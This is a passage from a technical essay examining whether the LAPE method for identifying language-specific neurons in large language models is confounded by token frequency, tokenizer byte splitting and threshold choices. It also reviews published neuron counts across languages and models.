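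The last two rows show that scores and bounds from different sets of languages aren't comparable. The neuron that is active on 60% of tokens in one language and 1% in the others would score 0.47 with seven languages and 1.31 with twenty-one, the number of languages that Gurgurov and colleagues compared. LAPE's selection depends on a neuron's rank among all neurons in the model, and adding languages shifts every score.

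### Which corpus to count

All these calculations use frequency in the model's whole training corpus. If $m_k$ is the share of the corpus that is in language $k$, and $f_k(t)$ is how often token $t$ occurs within that language, the pooled frequency is

$$f(t) = \sum_k m_k\, f_k(t)$$

where code and other non-linguistic text count as further "languages". *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* uses pooled counts of this kind.

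Counting token frequency within each language would remove the confound by construction. Zipf's law holds roughly in every language, so if "rare" means rare within a language, every language has about the same share of rare tokens, and a neuron that tracks only frequency has close to the maximum entropy. Within-language counts measure how unusual a word is for speakers of that language, but a neuron could respond to that only if the model had already identified the language, so the neuron's activation would depend on information about language.

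A less obvious mistake would be to count tokens in the text used to compute LAPE. Tang and colleagues' sample has equal amounts of every language, so Indonesian is as common in it as English. A token that occurs only in Indonesian and makes up 1% of Indonesian text would make up about 0.14% of a sample split equally among seven languages. In Llama 2's training data, which is 0.03% Indonesian, it would make up only about three tokens in a million, nearly 500 times less.

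### Low-resource text can consist of common tokens

The Indonesian token in the example is rare because no other language uses it. Much low-resource text consists of tokens that other languages also use, and the example does not apply to those tokens.

The clearest case is text that the tokenizer breaks into bytes. Computers store an unaccented Latin letter as one byte and most Indic, Ethiopic or Chinese characters as three. Many tokenizers keep a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, so that they can spell out any character missing from the vocabulary. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran public text in 33 languages through the tokenizers of three open models and counted how many of the resulting tokens were pieces of broken-up characters:

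| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.033% |
| Hindi | 0.12% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Thai | 0.06% | 13.4% | 0.29% |
| Khmer | 12.2% | 50.3% | 96.0% |
| Armenian | 9.8% | 81.5% | 90.7% |
| Amharic | 45.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

These byte tokens are common even though Amharic is rare, because the same bytes also encode rare Chinese characters, emoji and several other scripts. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the typical one makes up about 2 in every 100,000 tokens of Qwen3.8's training data, roughly five times the average for a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens.

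Suppose the low-resource language in the worked example were like Amharic in MiniCPM5-2B, where about 88% of tokens are bytes. At most the other 12% could be rare. The neuron would then be active on no more than about 13% of the language's tokens and would score about 1.91, so LAPE would not select it.

However, bytes can also make a neuron look language-specific for reasons unrelated to rarity. A neuron that responds to byte tokens would get a low score because it would be highly active in Amharic and almost inactive in English and Russian. Even when the bytes are common, a neuron in a later layer could respond to the rarity of a word if the model has already combined the bytes into that word. To detect this, a researcher would need to count words as well as tokens.

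The same tokenizer can split neighbouring languages differently. *Efficiency Measured in English* (Pramod, 2026) examines TinyLlama, a small model that uses Llama 2's tokenizer. Raw bytes make up 89.4% of its tokens for text in the Kannada script and 93.6% for Odia, but only 19.7% for Tamil. Tamil words still take more than eleven tokens each, which suggests that the tokenizer mostly splits them into single Tamil characters. Few other languages use those characters, so the tokens are probably rare in a mostly English corpus. A neuron that responds to rare tokens could therefore be active on Tamil and fairly inactive on Kannada.

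A larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026), a standard byte-level tokenizer with a 64,000-token vocabulary still used exactly three tokens per character for short words in Ol Chiki and Tifinagh, scripts used in India and North Africa.

For languages in Latin script, by contrast, the tokenizer can build words from pieces it learned from other languages. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) measured tokenization premiums, the number of tokens a text takes relative to its English version, on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With six widely used tokenizers, the premium was 1.59 to 1.84 for Quechua and 1.42 to 2.08 for Swahili. With a seventh, built for the Portuguese model Tucano, Quechua's premium was only 1.21. So a vocabulary designed for Portuguese can encode Quechua fairly efficiently, presumably with pieces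 that are common in Portuguese.

Languages written in Latin script can also have high premiums. Yorùbá, which marks tones and some vowels with diacritics, had a premium of 3.14 even with the newest OpenAI tokenizer that Câmara tested. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) found that Yorùbá had the highest GPT-4o premium of the languages they tested, and concluded that script alone does not explain the differences.

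The premium can fall as tokens become rarer, so it is not a reliable measure of rarity. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) found that premiums among tokenizers in use in 2026 ranged from 2.43 (Gemma 3) to 14.32 (Mistral's Tekken) for Khmer, and from 1.34 (Gemma 3) to 4.56 (Qwen3) for Hindi. A tokenizer with a low premium for Khmer has longer Khmer tokens, which occur almost nowhere else and are rare unless the training data include a lot of Khmer. When the premium is high, the tokenizer splits Khmer into short pieces or bytes that often occur in other text too. Tokenizers with lower premiums could therefore make the frequency confound worse, unless their developers also add training text in these languages. This is an inference from how tokenizers work, and Serval did not measure token frequencies.

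One result from Verma and colleagues fits poorly with token frequency as the main cause of low entropy scores. Rewriting non-Latin languages in Latin letters should replace many script-specific tokens with shared Latin fragments. If those fragments are common, the languages' token-frequency distributions should become more alike, and neurons that track only frequency should become less selective. But the neurons LAPE selected on the rewritten text tended to have lower entropy than those it selected on the original text, although the difference was mild in Llama. The comparison is loose because the two sets contain mostly different neurons and some of the Latin fragments may be rare.

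### Estimating frequencies without the training data

Few developers publish their training data, so researchers usually have to estimate the pooled frequencies. Zhang and colleagues used two methods to estimate how often models had seen each byte.

Their first method follows the pooled formula. They ran 540 MB of public web pages, encyclopedia articles, conversations, code and mathematics through the model's tokenizer, counted the tokens in each part, and weighted the counts by each of six assumed training mixtures. For Qwen3.8, the estimated share of broken-up characters varied from 0.15% to 0.27% when the mixture contained only major languages. It rose to 0.66% when smaller languages made up a tenth of the mixture.

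Tokens that occur in only one language are more sensitive to the assumptions. If the assumed share of Khmer is ten times too high, so is the estimated frequency of every token that occurs only in Khmer. When each frequency band spans a factor of three, that error moves the token by about two bands. Small samples also limit the method. With 10 to 30 MB of text per source, Zhang and colleagues could not resolve frequencies below about one in ten million.

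The tokenizer contains some information about the mixture. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) inferred the mixture from the order of the merges in byte-pair encoding. Each merge implies that one pair was the most common at that point, which limits the possible share of each language in the sample. They combined these constraints to solve for the language shares, and recovered the mixtures very accurately for tokenizers they had trained themselves.

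Developers may train a tokenizer on different data from the model. Hayase and colleagues estimate that 48% of the data used to learn the merges Meta added for Llama 3 was not in English. Takase and Honda estimate that less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's training data is in languages other than English. Token frequency should be calculated from the model's training data, because using the tokenizer's would make tokens from low-resource languages look far too common.

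Zhang and colleagues' second method estimates the frequency of each byte from the model's weights. A model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token, and training tends to lengthen the vectors of tokens that occur often. Qwen3.8-27B also has 243 unused vectors that pad out the embedding table. Their median length is 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens, which indicates how long a vector is when its token never appeared in training. The researchers plotted vector length against estimated frequency for ordinary tokens, then used the plot to read each byte's frequency from the length of its vector.

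The frequencies estimated from vector lengths agreed with the first method to within a factor of four for Qwen3.8-27B, and much more closely for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. For Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B, they were 50 to 60 times too low, because in those models the vectors become shorter again for the most common tokens. The lengths are therefore useful for checking whether a token appeared in a model's training data at all, but they are too imprecise to place tokens in narrow frequency bands.

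Because these estimates are so uncertain, a single value for the bound would be misleading. A researcher could compute the bound under several plausible mixtures and rule out a purely frequency-based explanation only for neurons that score below every value.

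## How the cutoffs decide which neurons are counted

Researchers identify language-specific neurons by their low scores, but they also have to choose what counts as firing, how often a neuron must fire, how many of the lowest-scoring neurons to keep, and which languages to assign each one to. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* calls LAPE "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". Each of these choices can also affect whether frequency-sensitive neurons are counted.

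### What counts as firing

Tang and colleagues count a neuron as firing when the output of its non-linear function is above zero. In Llama models, that function is SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 and so never changes the sign. A neuron therefore fires when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Zero is the obvious dividing line for ReLU, an older function that turns every negative input into zero. SiLU instead turns negative inputs into small negative outputs, down to about −0.28. The model then multiplies these outputs by the second number mentioned earlier, so a neuron that counts as inactive can still affect the model.

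A different threshold would change which neurons look selective. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for common tokens and on 1 for rare ones. With a threshold of 0, the neuron fires on 50% of common tokens and 84% of rare ones. If 60% of tokens are rare in one language and 5% in each of six others, as in the earlier example, the neuron scores 1.94, just under the maximum of 1.95. With a threshold of 2, it fires on 2.3% of common tokens and 15.9% of rare ones, and its score falls to 1.79. A higher threshold magnifies a mild sensitivity to rarity, and would also magnify a mild sensitivity to language. The lower bound derived earlier (1.23 for this mix of tokens) applies at any threshold.

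A researcher could also set the threshold at a percentile, for example by counting only the top 10% of activations. If each neuron has a separate threshold for each language, every neuron fires on 10% of the tokens in every language and gets the maximum LAPE. Using one threshold per neuron, computed over all the languages together, avoids this. With equal amounts of text in seven languages, a neuron's activation probabilities then add up to 0.70. A floor of 0.515 would then be a strict test of selectivity by itself, because a neuron could exceed it in one language only by having at least 74% of its activity there, which keeps its LAPE below about 1.05.

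Tang and colleagues tried a variant that replaces the activation probability with the average activation. It separated languages less cleanly. For example, switching off the neurons it assigned to Indonesian also damaged the model's Spanish.

#### The gate or the product

In Llama models, a neuron multiplies its gate activation (the output of SiLU) by a second number and passes on the product. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compared gate activations with these products in Llama 3.1 8B and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. Gate activations were positive on about a quarter of tokens. The products were positive on about half, and every layer's average was within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

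This leaves LAPE very little to measure. If the gate is positive with probability $p$, the second number is positive with probability $s$, and the two signs are independent, the product is positive with probability

$$p\,s + (1-p)(1-s)$$

When $s$ is one half, the product is positive on half of tokens whatever $p$ is. When $s$ is 0.55, a neuron whose gate is positive on 60% of tokens in one language and 1% in the other six has a positive product on 51% of tokens in the first language and 45% in the others. Its LAPE rises from 0.47 when computed from the gate's sign to 1.945 when computed from the product's sign, which is almost exactly the maximum.

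To test how selective a set of neurons is, the paper replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages, then divided the rise in loss on the neurons' own language by the rise on the others. When LAPE used the product instead of the gate, this ratio fell from 22.8 to 4.5 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 28.2 to 7.4 in SmolLM3, drops of 80% and 74%. The product would hide a neuron's response to rare tokens in the same way. Switching to it would therefore reduce the frequency confound but also discard most of the language signal.

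#### Neurons that are low in one language

Because LAPE counts only positive activations, it tends to miss neurons that distinguish a language by being unusually low in it. A neuron inactive in only one language has a score of 1.79, as calculated earlier, which is probably much too high for LAPE to select it. The paper's own method instead compares the whole distribution of activations in each language. Of the neurons it assigned to English, 63% to 72%, depending on the model, had a negative average activation on English text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons it assigned to English averaged 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other six languages.

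These neurons may be responding to token frequency rather than to English itself. In models trained mostly on English, English text has the most common tokens, so a neuron with low activation on common tokens and high activation on rare ones would show the same pattern. Giving the negative-average neurons their typical non-English values helped switch the model's output from English to another language, so they influence the choice of language, but this result doesn't establish what they respond to.

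### The activity floor

The floor can remove highly selective neurons as well as nearly silent ones. Consider two neurons:

- Neuron A is active on 50% of the tokens in one language and 1% in each of six others. Its largest scaled share is 0.50/0.56, or 0.893, and its LAPE is 0.53.
- Neuron B is active on 60% of the tokens in one language and 15% in each of the others. Its largest share is 0.60/1.50, or 0.40, and its LAPE is 1.75.

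Tang and colleagues' floor of 0.515 excludes A, which fires 50 times as often in its main language as in the others. B, which fires only four times as often, stays eligible, but LAPE selects it only if too few other eligible neurons have lower scores. The floors of 0.531 and 0.554 in the study of programming languages would also exclude A and keep B eligible.

Tang and colleagues also tested a rule that drops the entropy ranking and counts a neuron as specific to any language in which it is active on more than 95% of tokens. A neuron active on 97% of tokens in every language would then count as specific to all of them. Switching off the neurons chosen this way produced no clear language-specific pattern.

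A single floor for all languages favours those in which neurons fire more often. Suppose that neurons generally fire 20% more often on Japanese than on Vietnamese. A Japanese neuron active on 54% of Japanese tokens would exceed the floor of 0.515, but a Vietnamese counterpart active on 45% of Vietnamese tokens would not, even if both had the same LAPE. If many neurons respond to rare tokens, the languages with the rarest tokens would have this advantage. Taking the 95th percentile separately for each language would remove it, because 5% of neurons would then exceed the floor in every language. But this would also hide any real difference in how many neurons the languages use.

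The floor excludes some neurons that respond only to token frequency. The rare-token neuron from the previous section, which was active on 90% of rare tokens and 2% of others, exceeds the 0.515 floor only in a language where more than 56% of tokens are rare. Even a neuron that fired on every rare token and nothing else would pass only in a language where more than 51.5% of tokens are rare. The floor therefore excludes neurons that respond to a narrow band of very rare tokens, unless that band makes up most of some language's text, but it can still admit neurons that respond to a broad band.

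#### One floor for every layer

Neurons also fire more often in some layers than in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* found that gate activations were positive on 38% of tokens in the first layer, 16% in the least active middle layer and 48% in the last. The pattern was similar in SmolLM3, with 46% in the first layer, 18% in the least active layer and 45% in the last.

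A floor of around 0.5 is much easier to reach in a layer where the average neuron fires on 48% of tokens than in one where it fires on 16%. The floor may therefore contribute to the concentration of LAPE neurons in the bottom and top layers, which Tang and colleagues attribute to those layers' functions. This is an inference, because average firing rates do not show how many neurons in a layer exceed the floor.

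It can't be the whole explanation, either. For programming languages, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* found a second concentration of selected neurons in layers 18 to 22 of Llama 3.1 8B (counting from zero). On ordinary text, the average neuron in those layers fires on only about 18% to 20% of tokens. Repeating the selection with a separate floor for each layer would show how much of the pattern remains.

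### The selection percentile and the order of the cuts

Published descriptions of LAPE differ on whether the floor or the 1% cut comes first. A public implementation, *lsn-analysis / identify.py* by Hugging Face user tvkain, applies the floor first. It sets the entropy of every neuron below the floor to infinity, then selects the neurons with the lowest entropy until it reaches a fixed share of all the neurons in the model.

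The published totals are consistent with applying the floor before selecting 1% of neurons. Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons, which is 1%. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* reports 4,587 LAPE neurons out of about 458,000 in Llama 3.1 8B, also 1%. If the floor were applied after the selection, fewer than 1% would remain unless every selected neuron cleared it.

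Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons, the percentile selects the 100 with the lowest entropy, and 80 of those are nearly silent. Applying the percentile first and then the floor leaves 20 neurons. Applying the floor first leaves 100, because the next 80 eligible neurons replace the silent ones. These replacements have higher entropy, and some may activate unevenly across languages only because they respond to token frequency. Because the percentile fixes how many neurons are selected, LAPE finds the same number of language-specific neurons in any two models of the same size, however selective their neurons are.

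The floor also limits how many neurons are eligible for the quota. Each neuron has one activation probability per language, and 5% of all these values lie above the floor. With seven languages, that is an average of 0.35 values above the floor per neuron. The eligible share therefore ranges from 5% of neurons, if each eligible neuron exceeds the floor in all seven languages, to 35%, if each exceeds it in only one. Keeping 1% of all neurons thus means keeping between 1/35 and 1/5 of the eligible ones.

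When the quota is larger than the number of eligible neurons, entropy no longer affects which of them are kept. tvkain's script compares English and Basque and keeps 50% of neurons. With two languages, at most 10% of neurons can clear the floor, so the script keeps every neuron that does. It fills the remaining places with neurons below the floor, which its last step assigns to no language. A neuron active on 60% of both English and Basque tokens would therefore be on both languages' lists, even though its entropy is the maximum possible.

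The standard 1% is well below this limit, but Tang and colleagues also varied the share from 0 to 10%. With seven languages, a share above 5% could require more neurons than are eligible if most eligible neurons fire often in every language.

A percentile cutoff excludes all neurons that track only frequency unless it reaches LAPE values that frequency alone can produce. In the two-band example, the lowest such value was 1.23, so a cutoff at 0.9 would exclude all of these neurons and a cutoff at 1.5 could admit some. A 1% selection could end at 0.9 in one model and 1.5 in another, so a study should report the LAPE at the cutoff as well as the percentage.

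### Assigning neurons to languages

Tang and colleagues assign a neuron to every language in which it exceeds the floor, so their language counts for the largest Llama 2 model add up to 34,527, about 1.5 languages per neuron. Chinese and Japanese share about 25% of their neurons, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the languages' shared characters.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* appears to use a different rule for the same score. Its LAPE counts for the seven languages in Llama 3.1 8B add up to 4,587, the number of selected neurons, so each neuron belongs to one language. This means the counts in the two papers are not directly comparable, even for languages that appear in both.

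Assigning each neuron to only one language also makes token-frequency neurons harder to notice. Suppose a neuron responds to rare tokens, and Vietnamese and Japanese both have many of them. The first rule assigns it to both languages, which might lead a researcher to ask what two unrelated languages with different scripts have in common. The second rule assigns it only to the language with the slightly higher activation probability, so it looks like an ordinary Vietnamese or Japanese neuron.

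Under the first rule, however, a small change in the floor can change which languages a neuron is assigned to. A neuron active on 60% of Japanese tokens and 51% of Vietnamese tokens is assigned only to Japanese if the floor is 51.5%, but to both languages if it is 50.5%. A neuron that responds to rare tokens in both languages can therefore look specific to one because its activation probability in the other is just below the floor. Reporting each neuron's activation probability for every language would avoid this.

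The study of programming languages replaces the overall quota with an equal number of neurons for each language. The standard settings had given different numbers for different languages, which made the effects of switching neurons off harder to compare. The study instead selects about 400 neurons, the average, for each of eleven programming languages and English. This makes comparisons between interventions fairer, but the counts no longer contain any information about the languages. If a language has few selective neurons, its list also includes less selective ones, and token frequency could more easily explain their scores.

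### Adding the highest activation probability to the score

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, partly replaced the floor with a term in the score itself. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who counted byte tokens.) Their score is

$$\text{score} = \text{LAPE} - \lambda \max_k p_k$$

where $\max_k p_k$ is the neuron's highest activation probability in any language and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. They keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. A larger $\lambda$ favours neurons that fire often, including those that fire often in every language, so they choose its value automatically to keep the latter out of the selection. When *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* followed their procedure, $\lambda$ came to 0.341 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.297 for SmolLM3 and 0.441 for Qwen3 4B.

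An activation probability is at most 1, so with $\lambda$ = 0.341 the new term can lower a score by at most 0.341. It can therefore reorder two neurons only if their entropies differ by less than that. Neuron A's score falls from 0.53 to 0.36. This puts it ahead of a neuron that is active on 6% of tokens in one language and 0.1% in the others, whose score falls only from 0.47 to 0.45. Neuron B's score falls from 1.75 to 1.54, so it still ranks far behind both.

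After the selection, Zhang and colleagues count the languages in which each neuron exceeds a threshold, again set at the top 5% of all activation probabilities. They call a neuron "language-specific" if it exceeds the threshold in one language, "language-related" if it does so in several but not all, and "general" if it does so in all of them. The same floor therefore applies again at this stage. If the floor is 0.515, neuron A scores low enough to be a strong candidate but exceeds the threshold in no language, so it fits none of the three categories.

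The new term doesn't separate a response to language from a response to rarity. A rare-token neuron fires most often in the language with the most rare tokens, and it gets the same reduction as a neuron that fires just as often because it responds to the language itself. The "language-related" category may be more useful here because it would include neurons that fire on rare tokens in several low-resource languages, along with neurons that respond to a shared script or vocabulary.

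Zhang and colleagues also computed the activation probabilities on different text, using answers to maths problems in ten languages instead of encyclopedia articles. Digits and mathematical symbols are much the same in all ten, which probably makes the languages' mixes of common and rare tokens more alike and so limits any frequency effect.

### Applying LAPE to sparse autoencoder features

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* adapted LAPE to sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.2 1B. Each layer has 131,072 features, and at most 32 are active on any token, so the average feature is active on no more than about 0.02% of tokens. The 95th percentile of the activation probabilities was only 0.0007 (0.07%), and a floor that low excludes almost nothing.

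The paper therefore uses different cutoffs. A feature must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text examples in at least one language. It then belongs to every language in which its activation probability is at least half its maximum, and the paper calls it language-specific if it belongs to only one. In a comparison of 15 languages, 540 of about two million features met these conditions.

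The selection, as the paper describes it, no longer includes an entropy cutoff. A feature active on 20% of tokens in one language and 9% in each of the other fourteen would meet the 10% and 50% rules, even though its entropy is 2.68, close to the maximum of 2.71 for 15 languages. This is possible because the 50% rule compares the top language with each of the others separately, while entropy depends on how activity is spread over all of them.

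The lower floor also lets in features that respond to a narrow range of frequencies. In an earlier example, very rare tokens made up 40% of one language's text and 1% of each of the others'. A feature active only on those tokens would fail a floor of 51.5% but pass one of 10%, and the 50% rule would assign it to a single language.

The 98% rule is unlikely to remove such a feature. The paper's examples average about 40 tokens. If 10% of a language's tokens are rare and they are spread at random, about 98.5% of 40-token examples contain at least one rare token. The rule is better at removing features for particular topics or names, which occur in only some texts.

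The table compares the rules on six invented neurons in seven languages. The last column treats the neurons as if they were sparse features and leaves out the 98% rule.

| Neuron | Activation probability: top language, each of the other six | LAPE | Clears a floor of 0.515? | LAPE − 0.341 × highest probability | Meets the 10% and 50% rules for one language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.01 | 0.53 | No | 0.36 | Yes |
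| B | 0.60, 0.15 | 1.75 | Yes | 1.54 | Yes |
| Nearly silent | 0.06, 0.001 | 0.47 | No | 0.45 | No |
| Responds to rare tokens | 0.548, 0.064 | 1.42 | Yes | 1.23 | Yes |
| Responds only to very rare tokens | 0.40, 0.01 | 0.62 | No | 0.48 | Yes |
| Active everywhere | 0.95, 0.95 | 1.95 | Yes | 1.62 | No |

Every rule either counts both neuron A and the neuron that responds only to very rare tokens or excludes both. Their activation probabilities are nearly the same, so no cutoff on those probabilities could reliably separate neurons like them.

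### Reporting a threshold sweep

Since no single set of cutoffs is clearly right, a study should show how its results change with the cutoffs. Most of this takes little compute, because once a researcher has stored every neuron's activation probability in every language, only changing the definition of firing requires running the model again. The following procedure would cover the choices above.

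1. State whether firing refers to the gate activation or the product, and give the threshold. During the first run, count activations above zero and above one or two higher values.
2. Start from Tang and colleagues' settings and change one at a time, for example the floor to the 90th and 98th percentiles and the selection percentile to 0.5%, 2% and 5%. Then try the combinations.
3. Repeat the selection with a separate floor for each language, and again with a separate floor for each layer.
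4. For each setting, report the value of the floor, the share of neurons that clear it, the entropy of the last neuron selected, and the number of neurons assigned to each language. Also report how many neurons belong to more than one language.
5. Compare the selected sets using Jaccard similarity, but only between sets of equal size. A 1% selection that lies entirely inside a 2% selection has a similarity of just 0.5, although the ranking has not changed. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* matches the number of neurons in this way when it compares methods at different percentiles.
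6. Split the text into two halves by document and run the selection on each. The disagreement between the halves shows how much of the change in step 5 could be noise. This matters more for small samples, such as the later paper's 100,000 tokens per language, a thousandth of what Tang and colleagues used.
7. For each setting, count the selected neurons whose LAPE is below the lowest score that frequency alone could produce. As the selection percentile rises, this count stops growing once the cut passes that score, while the total keeps rising with the quota.

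## Reading the neuron counts for low-resource languages

English has the fewest language-specific neurons in every LAPE count below that includes it, and low-resource languages often have the most. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if LAPE selects neurons that respond to rare tokens. But several other explanations predict much the same pattern, and the published figures rule out only simple versions of them.

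### The published counts

Tang and colleagues counted 836 English neurons in the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 4,980 for Vietnamese, 5,153 for Chinese, 5,216 for Japanese, 6,082 for French, 6,106 for Indonesian and 6,154 for Spanish.

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov and colleagues counted neurons for 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B at several selection percentiles. The table gives the counts for 13 of these languages.

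| Language | Lowest 1% | Lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 5,687 |
| Hindi | 781 | 3,199 |
| Chinese | 681 | 2,286 |
| Maltese | 617 | 5,043 |
| Korean | 556 | 1,484 |
| Turkish | 476 | 2,916 |
| Afrikaans | 455 | 3,803 |
| Danish | 431 | 3,344 |
| Russian | 394 | 1,546 |
| Dutch | 363 | 2,680 |
| German | 284 | 1,965 |
| French | 269 | 1,786 |
| English | 61 | 151 |

The ranking of languages by neuron count depends on the percentile. Korean has the sixth-highest count of the 21 languages at 1% and the second-lowest at 5%, while the counts for Maltese and Afrikaans grow about eightfold. A neuron that responds to a script found in only one of the languages can have an entropy near zero, so it is selected at a low percentile. Token frequency alone tends to produce only moderately low entropy, so neurons that respond to rare tokens should be selected at higher percentiles. The growth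 for Maltese and Afrikaans fits this, but neurons that respond to several related languages also have moderately low entropy and could also explain it.

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 18 languages in six models, using the same sentences translated into each language. Qwen2.5 was trained mainly on Chinese and English, Gemma 2 mainly on English, and SeaLLMs3 mainly on Southeast Asian languages.

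| Language | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | SeaLLMs3 7B | SeaLLMs3 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 65 | 49 | 97 | 30 | 114 |
| Dutch | 61 | 223 | 352 | 672 | 126 | 238 |
| French | 42 | 204 | 343 | 897 | 109 | 220 |
| Italian | 45 | 185 | 327 | 637 | 107 | 203 |
| Portuguese | 33 | 189 | 354 | 633 | 75 | 195 |
| Russian | 64 | 262 | 226 | 444 | 135 | 256 |
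| Chinese | 72 | 362 | 299 | 887 | 196 | 436 |
| Japanese | 139 | 495 | 351 | 690 | 309 | 573 |
| Indonesian | 43 | 126 | 108 | 382 | 56 | 137 |
| Malay | 48 | 178 | 131 | 377 | 71 | 203 |
| Vietnamese | 52 | 214 | 216 | 435 | 86 | 224 |
| Thai | 155 | 311 | 267 | 507 | 164 | 292 |
| Turkish | 132 | 286 | 159 | 668 | 219 | 355 |
| Estonian | 156 | 638 | 176 | 504 | 355 | 806 |
| Tamil | 550 | 1,127 | 325 | 457 | 1,085 | 1,053 |
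| Swahili | 177 | 1,231 | 184 | 551 | 435 | 1,297 |
| Haitian Creole | 71 | 968 | 73 | 383 | 210 | 832 |
| Quechua | 172 | 1,644 | 110 | 434 | 333 | 1,426 |

The paper calls these figures proportions, but they are whole numbers and look like counts. They add up to 8,708 for Gemma 2 2B and 2,021 for Gemma 2 9B, although a 1% selection should keep more neurons in the larger model. Comparing languages within a model is therefore safer than comparing raw counts between models.

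Rahmanisa and colleagues note the high neuron counts for Quechua, Swahili and Tamil in some models. They suggest that such languages need more dedicated neurons because they are complex or rare in the training data.

There are large exceptions. In SeaLLMs3 7B, Portuguese, Dutch and Japanese have the most neurons, and Haitian Creole has fewer than any language except English. In SeaLLMs3 1.5B, French and Chinese have the most, each with about twice as many as Quechua. In Gemma 2 9B, Haitian Creole has an unremarkable count, about the same as Chinese.

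*Sharing Matters* (2024) used a different method of identifying neurons to compare the share specific to English, German, French, Russian and Chinese on a test of factual knowledge, and found no consistent pattern. All five languages have plenty of training data, so the result offers little evidence about low-resource languages. But it suggests that the very low count for English may be partly due to LAPE, which tends to miss neurons that are unusually inactive on one language.

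### Six explanations and what they predict

More than one of these explanations could be true at once.

| Explanation | Prediction that would help separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| Dedicated capacity: the model develops separate machinery for the language | Further training on the language raises its count |
| Shared neurons: the model processes its main language with neurons that serve all languages | Every main training language has a low count, whatever its script |
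| Distinctive script | Languages with a script of their own have the highest counts, and training share makes no difference among languages with the same script |
| Rare tokens | Within each language, the selected neurons fire mostly on the rarer tokens |
| Higher firing rate: neurons in general fire more often on the language | The differences shrink when each language has its own activity floor |
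| Choice of comparison languages | A language's count in the same model changes when the other languages change |

No published table directly tests the predictions about rare tokens and firing rates, but the counts allow weaker tests. If rare tokens are responsible, languages with less training data should usually have more neurons than other languages in the same script, and further training on a language should lower its count.

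### Training share within one script

Llama 2 is the only one of these models with a published training share for each language, and its neuron counts don't follow those shares. Its training data has more than five times as much French as Indonesian, but the two languages' counts differ by only 24. Vietnamese, whose share is between theirs, has about 1,100 fewer neurons than either. However, if Indonesian text consists largely of fragments shared with English, its tokens may be no rarer than French ones.

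Llama 3.1 fits the prediction better. At the 1% cutoff, the Latin-script languages other than English, in order of increasing neuron count, are French (269), German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Afrikaans, Turkish and Maltese (617). This order roughly follows how much text each language has on the web, with Turkish as the clearest exception. Script can't explain the twofold difference, since these languages share an alphabet. A precise test isn't possible because Gurgurov and colleagues give only a combined training share, about 5%, for all languages other than English.

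Relatedness complicates the comparison. Turkish has no close relative among the 21 languages, and Maltese's nearest relative, Arabic, uses another script. Neurons that serve these two languages may therefore have fewer other languages to fire on, which would lower their entropy. Comparing close relatives reduces this problem:

- Afrikaans has more neurons than Dutch, 455 against 363 at the 1% cutoff, and the two languages share 250.
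- Malay has more than Indonesian in five of Rahmanisa and colleagues' six models, by 12% to 48%. In SeaLLMs3 1.5B it has five fewer.
- Haitian Creole, which takes most of its vocabulary from French, has more neurons than French in the Gemma and Qwen models but far fewer in both SeaLLMs3 models.

The smaller language of each pair thus usually has more neurons, as the frequency explanation predicts. But a small training share could also lead to higher firing rates or more dedicated neurons, so these pairs can't separate the three explanations. That would require each language's token frequencies, which none of these papers reports. Malay and Indonesian would make a good test because much of their vocabulary is the same. If most of their tokens are too, the frequency explanation predicts similar neuron counts even though their training shares differ.

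### Further training on a language

Sarasua and Saralegi (2025), in *Hizkuntzetarako neurona espezifikoak LLMetan?*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama-eus-8B, the same model further trained on Basque. They ran LAPE on a million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of Basque, French, Spanish and English. Basque had the most neurons in both models and English the fewest. Llama-eus-8B had about 17% fewer Basque neurons than Llama 3.1 8B, and more neurons for each of the other three languages.

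The frequency explanation predicts a fall in Basque's neuron count, while the simplest version of dedicated capacity predicts a rise. Script can't be the cause of the fall, because Basque uses the Latin alphabet in both models. The increases for the other languages are weaker evidence, because LAPE's quota is fixed and they will tend to gain neurons when one language loses them.

The fall has other possible causes. Sarasua and Saralegi propose that when a language becomes central to a model, knowledge of that language spreads over a very large number of neurons, leaving fewer specific to it. They describe this as an untested hypothesis. Neurons might also fire less often on Basque once the model predicts it better.

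It is also unclear how much the further training changed token frequency. Adapting a model usually takes far less text than training it from scratch, so Basque tokens were probably still rare across both training stages, even though they were common in the second. A neuron's response might, however, depend more on the recent text. The comparison also covers only one pair of models and doesn't estimate how much the counts vary between text samples.

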